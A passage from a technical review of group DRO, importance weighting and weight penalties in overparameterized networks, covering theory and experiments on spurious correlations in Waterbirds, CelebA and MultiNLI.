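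The linearized network is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$, so the earlier theorems apply to it. The remaining step is to show that a wide enough network stays close to its linearization throughout training, even as the group weights change.

Their Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks trained with squared loss and group weights that converge to positive limits. If the same network is trained from the same random starting point, once with the group weights and once with ERM, then with high probability over that starting point, the two outputs on any new input of norm at most one differ after unlimited training by at most a constant times $\tilde d^{-1/4}$, where $\tilde d$ is the width of the layers. Halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide. They say they can prove a rate close to $\tilde d^{-1/2}$, which would reduce that factor to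 about four.

In practice, the theorem covers networks that hardly learn features. To repair a flaw in an earlier proof, Zhai and colleagues start the output layer's weights at zero, so every parameter below that layer initially has a gradient of exactly zero. The linearization is therefore a linear model on top of random, frozen hidden layers. By contrast, a ResNet50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds starts from features learned on other photographs and may change them further. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that results about such networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

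The theorem also excludes logarithmic loss, which is the usual choice. A network's linearization is accurate only near the starting parameters. With squared loss, the parameters stop at a finite distance from that point, but logarithmic loss without a penalty drives them to infinity. This doesn't matter in a linear model, because the gradient of the output is the input whatever the parameters are. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the parameters and grows without bound as they do, so the linearization becomes inaccurate. Zhai and colleagues therefore treat logarithmic loss in wide networks only with a penalty that keeps the parameters finite. Their theorems don't cover the case that started the discussion, a neural network trained on logarithmic loss without a penalty until it fits every training example.

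Two other results come closer to that case. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the max-margin result in 2020 from linear models to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In their experiments with small networks on images, the margin kept growing after training error had reached zero. Xu and colleagues show that for homogeneous networks with group weights and a penalty on the size of the parameters, the margin of the solution with the lowest penalized loss tends to the largest achievable margin as the penalty shrinks to zero, whatever the weights. But gradient descent may not find that solution, and two networks with the same margin can still make different predictions on new inputs.

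### Experiments with deep networks

The first evidence that the effect of weights fades in practical networks came before most of this theory. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained the network with each one from nine random starting points for 1,000 passes over the data. After each pass they recorded the share of test images that the network classified as dogs.

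Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share, but the effect faded. After 1,000 passes, there was no clear relation between weights and predictions for most settings. The unregularized networks were 80% to 85% accurate on the test images. On average, 82% of the 17 settings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly unfair and could mask a small effect of the weights, because the first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which are less noisy than single runs.

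The effect of the weights fades slowly, as the theory suggests. It began to fade well after the networks had fitted all the training data, and some networks needed up to 200 passes to settle. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to stabilize, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

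They checked several alternative explanations. Flipping 5% of the training labels in each class made no difference, since the network could still fit them all. Switching the optimizer to Adam didn't either, although Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam has a different implicit bias. When one class had fewer training images, weighting the classes to compensate did not balance the predictions. This experiment is the closest to the problem of small groups, but they weighted whole classes, and none of their experiments included a spurious attribute.

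Byrd and Lipton found two exceptions. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters, with a coefficient of 0.001, preserved part of the weighting's effect. This fits the theory, because such a penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout does not stop that growth, and it did not preserve the effect. The second exception was a residual network with batch normalization, which was still affected by the weighting after 1,000 passes through the training data. The effect vanished when they removed batch normalization, and they could not explain why.

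Batch normalization does not make weights work reliably, however. *Consistent Batch Normalization for Weighted Loss in Imbalanced-Data Environment* (2020) reports an experiment with airplanes and deer as small classes and trucks as the large one. Weighting the loss raised accuracy on airplanes only from 2.3% to 4.6%. Applying the weights to the batch statistics as well raised it to 18.6%, and accuracy on trucks fell from 99.9% to 95.0%. Weighting the loss alone may help so little because the large class still dominates the averages that batch normalization uses to rescale the signals.

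*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) largely replicates Byrd and Lipton's results, although it is a single-author preprint with three random starting points per setting. On cats and dogs, weights of up to 128:1 had stopped having an effect by about pass 230. The penalty restored some of the effect, except when class sizes were unequal, and dropout restored none. On a dataset of interlocking half-moons, the weights still affected a linear classifier, which cannot separate the moons, after 10,000 passes, but they no longer affected a small neural network that could.

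Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the order in which a network learns to tell classes apart. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting the loss, the network could tell the large classes apart by step 40, the large from the small by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only by step 183. With re-weighting, it made all these distinctions by about step 70.

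They explain this with a simplified model that replaces the network's features with one freely trainable vector per example and uses squared loss. Its final outputs are the same with and without weights, but this follows from reaching zero loss, since every model with zero squared loss gives exactly the correct outputs on the training data. The simplified model can't process new examples, so it can't be used to test whether two models that fit the training data perfectly would differ on them. It is more useful for explaining how weights affect the speed of learning. The time the model needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of that distinction in the labels, and this strength is about $\sqrt{R}$ times greater for the large classes when they have $R$ times as many examples as the small ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size cancel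 this difference.

These experiments may also help explain why Sagawa and colleagues gained 16.9 points with group DRO on Waterbirds when they trained to convergence. Their ResNet50 had both of the features that preserved the effect of importance weights for Byrd and Lipton, batch normalization and an L2 penalty, although the penalty was ten times weaker than Byrd and Lipton's. Convergence is also logarithmic, so 300 passes over the data may have been too few for the two models to become the same. Neither reason is a full explanation, because the same network with the same settings gained nothing from group DRO on CelebA.

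## Why that shared model fails small groups

Even if the group weights don't change where training ends, that alone doesn't explain why the shared model does badly on small groups. Networks that fit all their training data often do well on average but badly on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues investigated why in a 2020 paper by varying the size of the model.

### Worst-group error as the model grows

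They trained the models on the reweighted objective, in which every group counts equally. On CelebA they widened the layers of a small residual network, ResNet10. Worst-group test error was 25.6% at width 1 and rose above 60% in wide networks. On Waterbirds they kept a pretrained ResNet18 fixed, computed a varying number of random features from its output, and fitted a logistic regression to them without a weight penalty. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 random features. Among models with enough features to reach zero training error, the best had 42.4%. Average test error fell as the models grew on both datasets, so anyone who looked only at the average would choose a large model.

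Worst-group test error rose with model size under the reweighted objective, whereas under ERM it was high at every size. Reweighting helps a small model by moving some of its training errors away from the small groups. A model large enough to fit every training example has no errors to move, so it loses the benefit of reweighting and ends up roughly where ERM would have left it. This doesn't explain why the ERM solution is so bad for small groups.

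### What it costs to memorize an example

Sagawa and colleagues explain this failure with a linear model on simulated data. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. The two agree in the majority of examples and differ in the minority. The model's inputs include a core feature, which is $y$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and a spurious feature, which is $a$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$. The other $N$ inputs are pure noise, and their variances add up to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

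The noise features let the model memorize training examples. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost orthogonal, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and barely affects the others. Raising the score by $c$ this way adds about $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. This does not help on new examples, because their noise is unrelated.

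Gradient descent on logarithmic loss tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. Memorizing makes the weights larger, so this classifier memorizes as little as possible.

Take 3,000 examples, 300 of them in the minority. Let the spurious feature be free of noise and the core feature have noise with a standard deviation of 10. There are two simple ways to fit all the examples:

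1. **Use the spurious feature.** A weight of 1 on it gives each of the 2,700 majority examples a score of 1, which is enough. The 300 minority examples get −1, so the model has to memorize them, raising each score by 2. The squared norm is about $1+300\times 4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1+1{,}200/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.
2. **Use the core feature.** Its sign is wrong for 46% of the examples, so the model has to memorize at least about 1,380 of them. It also has to raise the scores of many others that have the right sign but are below 1. Even with the best weight on the core feature, the squared norm is about $2{,}970/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, hardly less than the $3{,}000/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ that memorizing every example would take.

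The first way gives smaller weights unless $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is above about 1,770, where memorizing is so cheap that the weight on the spurious feature costs more than it saves. Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version with two bounds. Some classifier that uses the spurious feature fits all the data with

$$\|w\|^2 \;\le\; C_1 + C_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, while every classifier that fits all the data without the spurious feature has

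$$\|w\|^2 \;\ge\; C_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

$C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are positive constants. The first bound grows with the size of the minority and the second with the size of the dataset. If the minority is a small enough share of the dataset, the max-margin classifier must use the spurious feature.

Memorization no longer helps at test time. The network scores a new minority example mostly by the spurious feature, which points to the wrong label. In the bird data, the network would memorize the 56 training waterbirds on land and still classify most new ones by their background.

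A small model, by contrast, has no noise features it can use to memorize examples. The reweighted objective gives the minority and the majority equal total weight, so the spurious feature predicts the correct label for half of the weight and the wrong label for the other half. Using it therefore doesn't lower the loss, and the model has to rely on the core feature, even if that feature is noisy.

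Results from real networks are consistent with this. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that networks trained with ERM have a small gap between training and test accuracy on majority groups and a much larger one on minority groups. It describes minority examples as atypical, because they resemble a majority group with the same spurious attribute but have a different label. Some of the networks in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* had perfect training accuracy on minority groups and a worst-group test accuracy of almost zero. These results don't prove that the networks rely on the spurious feature because it reduces the amount they have to memorize, since any model that relies on that feature and has enough capacity would show the same gap.

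### When the core feature is the cheaper one

The memorization account also predicts when large models should be harmless. A model should rely less on the spurious feature if the core feature is less noisy. It should also rely less on it if the minority is larger, because it then has more exceptions to memorize. The following counts are for 3,000 examples and a spurious feature without noise.

| Minority examples | Standard deviation of the core noise | Examples to memorize when using the spurious feature | Examples to memorize when using the core feature (at least) |
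|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 300 | 1,380 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 476 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 300 | 68 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 1,500 | 1,380 |

The last column is a lower limit because it omits examples whose scores have the right sign but are too low. In the third row, using the core feature clearly requires less memorization. In the last row, the attribute is unrelated to the label, so the spurious feature doesn't help predict it.

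Sagawa and colleagues tested both factors in simulations with logistic regression on random features and the reweighted objective. They measure the second by the spurious-core information ratio,

$$r_{s:c}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

which is high when the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. The larger the majority share and the higher the ratio, the more worst-group error rose as the model grew. When the two groups were equal in size, the damage disappeared, and when the ratio was low, larger models had lower worst-group error.

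Their simulated data had 100 core features instead of one, each with a noise standard deviation of 10. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 1, so the second row of the table is closer to their simulation than the first. The spurious feature still has the advantage in that row, but by a much smaller factor.

Although the ratio is easy to define in simulated data, it is hard to measure in photographs, so the account remains mostly qualitative for real datasets. The *Reproducibility study* offers some support for it. When the spurious attribute was simple, such as background brightness or watermark opacity, models relied on it almost exclusively, and accuracy on the minority groups fell steeply. Accuracy averaged over the groups tended to be higher when the correlation was weaker and there was only one minority group.

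The main theorem of Sagawa and colleagues proves that the damage can be severe, but its conditions are demanding:

- Minority examples make up at most one in 2,001 of the training data, and there are at least 100 of them. The majority must therefore have at least 200,000.
- The variance of the core noise is at least 1.
- The variance of the spurious noise is at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. With 200,000 of them, this allows a standard deviation of about 0.06.
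- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is at most $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, which keeps memorization expensive.

With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier then has, with at least 99% probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. For some of the same data distributions, a reweighted classifier without noise features has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the dataset is large.

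Waterbirds is far from meeting these conditions. Its two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, make up 5% of the training pictures, about 100 times the share that the theorem allows. The simulations used a minority share of 10%, so they are better evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary imbalances. The theorem mainly shows that the mechanism exists in a case simple enough to analyze completely. The claim in the abstract is only that overparameterization "can hurt" minority groups when the data contain spurious correlations.

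### Other ways of fitting every example

The explanation so far has been the preference for small weights, but switching to another training method that also fits all the training data does not always give a better model. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear classifiers, there are data on which no such method does better.

The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals or two demographic groups. In both, an input is a core signal $y\mu_c$ plus a spurious signal $y\theta\mu_s$ plus noise. The number $\theta$, between −1 and 1, measures how the spurious signal relates to the label. The signal fully agrees with the label at $\theta=1$, is unrelated to it at 0, and is reversed at −1, as it is for a waterbird on land. The first environment has $\theta_1=1$, and the second has a different value $\theta_2$. A classifier's robust error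 is its highest error over all values of $\theta$.

For a classifier with weights $w$, the error at a given $\theta$ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,(w\cdot\mu_s)}{\sigma\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the classifier responds to the spurious signal at least as strongly as to the core signal, so that $w\cdot\mu_s\ge w\cdot\mu_c>0$, the fraction is zero or negative at $\theta=-1$. The error there is at least one half.

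The proof shows that fitting all the data forces the classifier into this position. The directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, and the input has far more dimensions than there are examples, so almost all the information a learner has about them comes from the training inputs. Any part of $w$ outside the span of those inputs has a negligible effect on predictions. The rest of $w$ is a weighted sum of the training examples. To classify all $N_1$ examples of the first environment with some margin, $w$ must put a certain total weight on them, and each one contains the full spurious signal.

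A classifier that ignores the spurious signal, $w=\mu_c$, also separates the training data in this setting, but no algorithm can reliably tell it apart from the many other separating classifiers using the data. The problem is solvable if a method is allowed to misclassify some training examples. Wald and colleagues train one classifier per environment on half the data, then use the other half to choose a combination of the two, under the constraint that positive examples have the same average score in both environments. If $\theta_2=0$, this constraint discards the classifier from the first environment. For any target error above zero, they find data parameters for which this procedure reaches the target with a probability of at least 99%, while every method that separates the same data with the specified margin has a robust error of at least one half.

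The theorem proves only that such parameters exist; they may not be typical. It applies to linear classifiers, and it requires more than 65 examples per environment and a $\theta_2$ above a limit that depends on the sample sizes. If the spurious signal is uninformative in the second environment, equal sample sizes are enough, provided that the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. If the spurious signal is fully reversed there, the first environment must be at least about 4,600 times as large as the second, a more extreme imbalance than the one in 2,001 of Sagawa and colleagues.

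Wald and colleagues also ran simulations with 800 examples from an environment with $\theta_1=1$ and 100 from one with $\theta_2=0$. They compared ERM with group DRO and four other methods for learning classifiers that work across environments. These methods clearly beat ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew and all of them reached perfect training accuracy, their robust accuracy fell to that of ERM. The two-stage method did not fit all the training data, and its robust accuracy stayed high.

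One experiment on Waterbirds used logistic regression on random features of a pretrained ResNet18, with a penalty for unequal false-negative rates on the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the difference until the model had about 1,000 features, roughly where its training error reached zero, and had no effect beyond that. In the two-stage version, the penalty narrowed the difference by a modest 20% on average at every model size.

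### Larger models under ERM

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from models trained without group weights. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ERM to train image networks (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and BERT language models until they fitted the training data. They varied depth and width, and started some networks from pretrained weights and others from random ones. Worst-group error never rose appreciably with size. It fell steadily for pretrained networks on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, with a reported improvement of about 18% from ResNet18 to ResNet152 on Waterbirds. Size made no clear difference on two CelebA tasks or for networks trained from scratch.

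This is consistent with the reweighting experiments, where worst-group error starts low in small models and rises to a high level. With ERM, it is already high in small models, so it has little room to rise. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with ERM, worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Choosing a larger network therefore does little harm for someone without group labels, but it can greatly increase worst-group error for someone who has them and relies on reweighting.

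The results with pretrained networks are harder to interpret, because a larger pretrained network may also have learned better features of birds than a smaller one. On the memorization account, a less noisy core feature leaves fewer examples to memorize, so pretraining could favor the core feature even though added capacity has the opposite effect. That would explain why size alone did not help networks trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues leave the effect of pretraining for future work, so they do not test this explanation.

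They also compare their ERM models with published group DRO results and advise using group DRO when group labels are available. Worst-group accuracy for ERM and group DRO was 39.5% and 84.6% on Waterbirds, 58.4% and 88.3% on CelebA, and 67.5% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. But the group DRO figures come from the 2019 paper, where group DRO worked well only with heavy regularization, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of regularization. The ERM figure on Waterbirds is also 20 points below the one in the 2019 paper, which shows how much these results depend on training settings.

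*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds, across four image and language benchmarks, that larger pretrained models generally improve worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes are balanced appropriately. Two common balancing methods, drawing small classes more often and giving them more weight in the loss, can make worst-group accuracy decline during training until it is no better than without balancing.

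Theoretical results are also mixed. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, study regression with two groups that have the same input distribution but whose outputs follow different linear functions. Their model resembles a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. Once the model has more features than training examples, adding features never increases the minority's error, regardless of the minority's share or how much the two functions differ. But when they analyzed ordinary linear regression on the raw inputs, extra parameters increased the minority's error if the data had little noise. They consider the linear model inadequate because this result disagrees with Pham and colleagues' findings in deep networks.

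For classification, by contrast, Maity and colleagues report that larger models always reduced the error on the majority. They helped the minority when the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was acute and harmed it when the angle was obtuse.

This loosely agrees with the simulations of Sagawa and colleagues. In their data, the best linear rule has weights on the core and spurious features proportional to $(1/\sigma_{\text{core}}^2,\;1/\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$ within the majority and $(1/\sigma_{\text{core}}^2,\;-1/\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2)$ within the minority. The angle between these two vectors is obtuse exactly when the spurious-core information ratio is above 1. The match is not exact because the inputs in that data are distributed differently in the two groups, but in both results, the harm occurs when the spurious feature is more informative than the core feature.

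A more recent argument for large models concerns another kind of robustness. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) define a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove, under assumptions about the data, that a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples cannot both fit noisy data closely and be stable. Doing both takes roughly as many parameters as examples times the input dimension. In their experiments on small images, stability and test accuracy both increased with network width. But stability is an average over the whole data distribution, so a group that makes up 1% of the data barely affects it. Von Berg and colleagues also assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and say that their results give no explicit bounds on the error when the distribution changes.

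## Strong weight penalties

Group weights stop mattering once a network can fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues made them matter again by adding a far stronger penalty on the squared size of the parameters than ResNet50 normally gets. Group DRO then minimizes

$$\max_g \hat L_g(\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2,$$

and ERM minimizes the average training loss plus the same penalty. An exact fit to every example needs parameters of a certain size. When $\lambda$ is large enough, parameters of that size cost more than the loss they save, so the best model leaves some loss on the training data. The objective then determines which group has most of it.

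### A penalty in the two-point example

The effect is easy to compute for the linear model with inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, labels 1 and −1, and squared loss. Zhai and colleagues penalize the distance from the starting point, $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|_2^2$, which is the same as penalizing the size of the parameters when training starts from zero. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

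$$\mu\,\theta=\sum_i q_i\,(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The parameters are therefore a combination of the inputs, in which $x_i$ has the coefficient $a_i=q_i(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)/\mu$. The remaining error on example $i$ is $\mu a_i/q_i$. For a given coefficient, a stronger penalty raises this error and a larger weight lowers it. As $\mu$ goes to zero, the errors vanish for any positive weights.

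| Penalty strength $\mu$ | Weights | Output for the first point (label 1) | Output for the second point (label −1) | Output for the new input $(0,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.999 | −0.990 | 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.998 | −0.998 | 0.000 |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to ERM on data in which the first group is nine times as large as the second. With a penalty of 1, this weighting classifies the first point correctly and the second incorrectly. If each point is its own group, group DRO ends with equal weights, because the two points are mirror images of each other. This lowers the largest group loss from 0.64 to 0.22 but raises the first point's loss from 0.08 to 0.22. With a penalty of 0.001, both weightings fit the data almost exactly, and their predictions for the new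 input differ by at most 0.003.

Logarithmic loss behaves similarly. A penalty stops the scores from growing without limit, so the constant shift that a weight causes in a score remains a sizeable part of that score.

### Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds. On CelebA they raised it to only 0.1, which was enough to control overfitting.

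| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 95.7 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 96.6 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.8 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.7 |

The penalty narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group. On CelebA the gap fell from about 59 points for both methods to 2.6 points for ERM and 6.7 for group DRO. Once the gap is small, worst-group accuracy on new data depends mostly on worst-group accuracy in training, which the objective controls. On Waterbirds, the ERM network's worst training group was waterbirds on land, and it classified 20 of the 56 (35.7%) correctly. The 36 it got wrong were nearly a third of its roughly 115 training mistakes, although the group has only 1.17% of the pictures.

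Under ERM, the stronger penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA. The large drop on Waterbirds suggests that the network had learned something about birds by fitting the 56 exceptions. If it had only memorized them, failing to fit 36 of them should have lowered accuracy on new pictures only slightly.

Because batch normalization interacts with the penalty, Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. Slower training can limit overfitting too, and they did not test the two changes separately, so the experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect. Even with the penalty, group DRO's training accuracy for waterbirds on land was 15.4 points above its test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for landbirds on land. If waterbirds on land were the worst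 group at test time, as seems likely, the network still classified all 56 of that group's training pictures correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the 2020 paper. They fitted logistic regression to 10,000 fixed random features of the Waterbirds images, so the penalty acted only on the final classifier, and varied the penalty from $10^{-9}$ to 100. With the reweighted objective, strongly penalized models that did not reach zero training error had the lowest worst-group error, while models with almost no penalty had the lowest average error. Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every penalty strength.

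They also varied the penalty and the model size together. As a reweighted model grows, its worst-group error levels off, at a lower value when the penalty is stronger. With a penalty of 10, large models beat small ones on Waterbirds and on the simulated data. With a penalty of 0.1 on CelebA, the ResNet10 network with the lowest worst-group error was still too small to fit all the data. The penalty reduces the harm from extra capacity but doesn't reliably remove it, and it made little difference in small models.

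Group DRO with a strong penalty also tolerates imperfect groups to some extent. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Language models and other penalties

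The penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than without a penalty. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy there only when they stopped training early. They don't explain why BERT differed from the image networks.

A more recent experiment on a language model did find a benefit. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. They used a variant of group DRO that gives extra weight only to groups whose loss stays high, with nine types of communication as groups. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1, which shrinks the parameters more at every step, lowered the validation loss in all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. The spread between the highest and lowest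 group losses fell by a third, from 0.12 (about 0.22–0.34) to 0.08 (about 0.21–0.29), though Fodeh and colleagues describe it as roughly halving.

We can learn little from this result about the conflict between groups. A penalty that lowers the loss in every group may just be reducing overfitting, which is likely with only 1,268 training sentences. The comparison also covers only the paper's own objective, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have helped ordinary fine-tuning as much.

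Two papers suggest that penalties can matter as much as the method they accompany. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares methods that train a model with masks marking the parts of an input it should ignore. On one dataset, four methods that also used a weight penalty had almost the same worst-group accuracy however many masks were available. Penalty strength hardly affected a fifth method, tuned without a penalty, because its mask-based term was already strong. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes a network's features instead of its parameters. On CelebA, as this penalty grew stronger, accuracy on blond people rose until it exceeded average accuracy. The paper reports clearly higher worst-group accuracy than ERM with weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA, but notes that too strong a penalty overwhelms the classification loss.

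### Penalties too weak to change the result

Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty changes little if the network still fits its training data almost perfectly. Their Theorem 6 concerns wide, fully connected networks with squared loss. Suppose that group-weighted training with a penalty brings the average training loss below $\epsilon$. With high probability over the random start, the network's output on any new input of norm at most one then differs from that of an unpenalized ERM network by

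$$O\big(\tilde d^{-1/4}+\sqrt{\epsilon}\big),$$

where $\tilde d$ is the width of the layers. The first term is the linearization error, which disappears as the width grows.

The second term follows from the span argument. In a linear model, the penalized solution and the ERM solution both lie in the span of the training inputs, shifted by the starting point. Their difference is therefore a combination of the inputs, and the errors that the penalized model leaves on the training data determine it completely. If the average loss is below $\epsilon$, the vector of those $n$ errors has a length of at most $\sqrt{2n\epsilon}$. The outputs on a new input of norm at most one then differ by at most

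$$\sqrt{\frac{2n\epsilon}{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is smaller the closer the training inputs are to being linearly dependent. Halving the bound requires a quarter of the training loss.

The bound is loose for a dataset of realistic size. With 4,795 examples of norm at most one, $\lambda_{\min}$ is at most 1, so an average loss of 0.001 gives a bound of at least 3.1, which is more than the distance between the labels 1 and −1. The theorem describes what happens as the training loss goes to zero, but it doesn't determine how small the loss has to be in practice.

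Theorem 9 gives a similar result for logarithmic loss, with the additional assumption that the weights settle at positive limits. The comparison is with the max-margin classifier of the linearized network, which doesn't depend on the weights. If the average training loss ends below $\epsilon$, the penalized network gives the same label as this classifier to every new input on which the classifier's score is larger in size than

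$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{-\log(2\epsilon)}}$$

for some constant $C$. This threshold falls very slowly. It is $0.51C$ at a training loss of 0.01 and still $0.28C$ at a loss of one in a million. Penalized and unpenalized models can therefore disagree on inputs near the decision boundary even when the training loss is tiny.

Zhai and colleagues repeated their experiment with six images of handwritten digits. With a penalty of 0.1, the training losses of ERM, reweighting and group DRO still went to zero, and the three parameter vectors converged to the same point. With a penalty of 10, the losses stayed above zero and the vectors remained different.

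They conclude that a penalty must significantly lower training performance to make a difference. The drop in accuracy can be small, since group DRO with the strong penalty still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training pictures correctly. But the theorems are about the loss, which is substantial when a network is right but not confident. They imply that a model with a training loss near zero is close to ERM, but a larger training loss does not guarantee a better model for small groups, and the penalized ERM networks are counterexamples.

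### Group adjustments

Even with a strong penalty, small groups have larger generalization gaps. Equal training losses then lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The square root comes from standard bounds on generalization error, which shrink with the number of examples at about this rate. It is a heuristic, because the real gap depends on the model and the added term does not.

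On Waterbirds the best value was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land therefore count as the worse of the two groups until their training loss is 0.23 below that of landbirds on land. These terms affect group DRO because they change which group has the highest adjusted loss, whereas in ERM they would only add a constant to the objective.

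Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, which removed more than a third of the errors, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$ the adjustment went too far, improving accuracy on the small groups at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% with almost no change in the average, but that gain is well within the sampling error for 180 test images of blond men.

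Group adjustments can't replace the weight penalty. The smallest group has the largest term added to its loss, and that loss cannot go below zero, so a model with zero loss on every example still minimizes the adjusted objective. A network that can fit every example could therefore reach the same solution as it would without the adjustments.

### Group DRO against fixed weights

When some training loss remains, fixed group weights also affect which model training finds. For convex losses, some fixed weights reproduce the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove this by treating training as a game in which one player picks the model to lower the loss and the other picks the mixture of groups to raise it. If the loss is convex and both sets of choices are convex and bounded, the order in which they choose doesn't change the resulting loss. The second player then has a best mixture, and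 the group DRO model minimizes the loss under that mixture. A weight penalty ensures that a linear model has only one minimizer for each mixture. Without the penalty, the weighted loss could have other minimizers that do worse on some group.

Weighting the groups equally can give an easier group too much weight, because it ignores how hard each group is to fit. Halving the second input of the two-point example to $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with the penalty still at 1, makes the second point harder to fit, since it now needs larger parameters. Equal weights then give outputs of 0.38 and −0.08, so the errors are 0.62 and 0.92. Group DRO instead uses weights of 0.29 and 0.71, which give outputs of 0.18 and −0.18 and an error of 0.82 on both points.

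When the loss isn't convex, the right weights may not exist, as in the counterexample with two data points. This can happen if each of two extreme parameters fits one point perfectly and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. Under any weights, one extreme has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so a compromise parameter with a loss of 0.6 on both points never minimizes the weighted loss. This proves that fixed weights can fail in principle, but not that they fail in neural networks.

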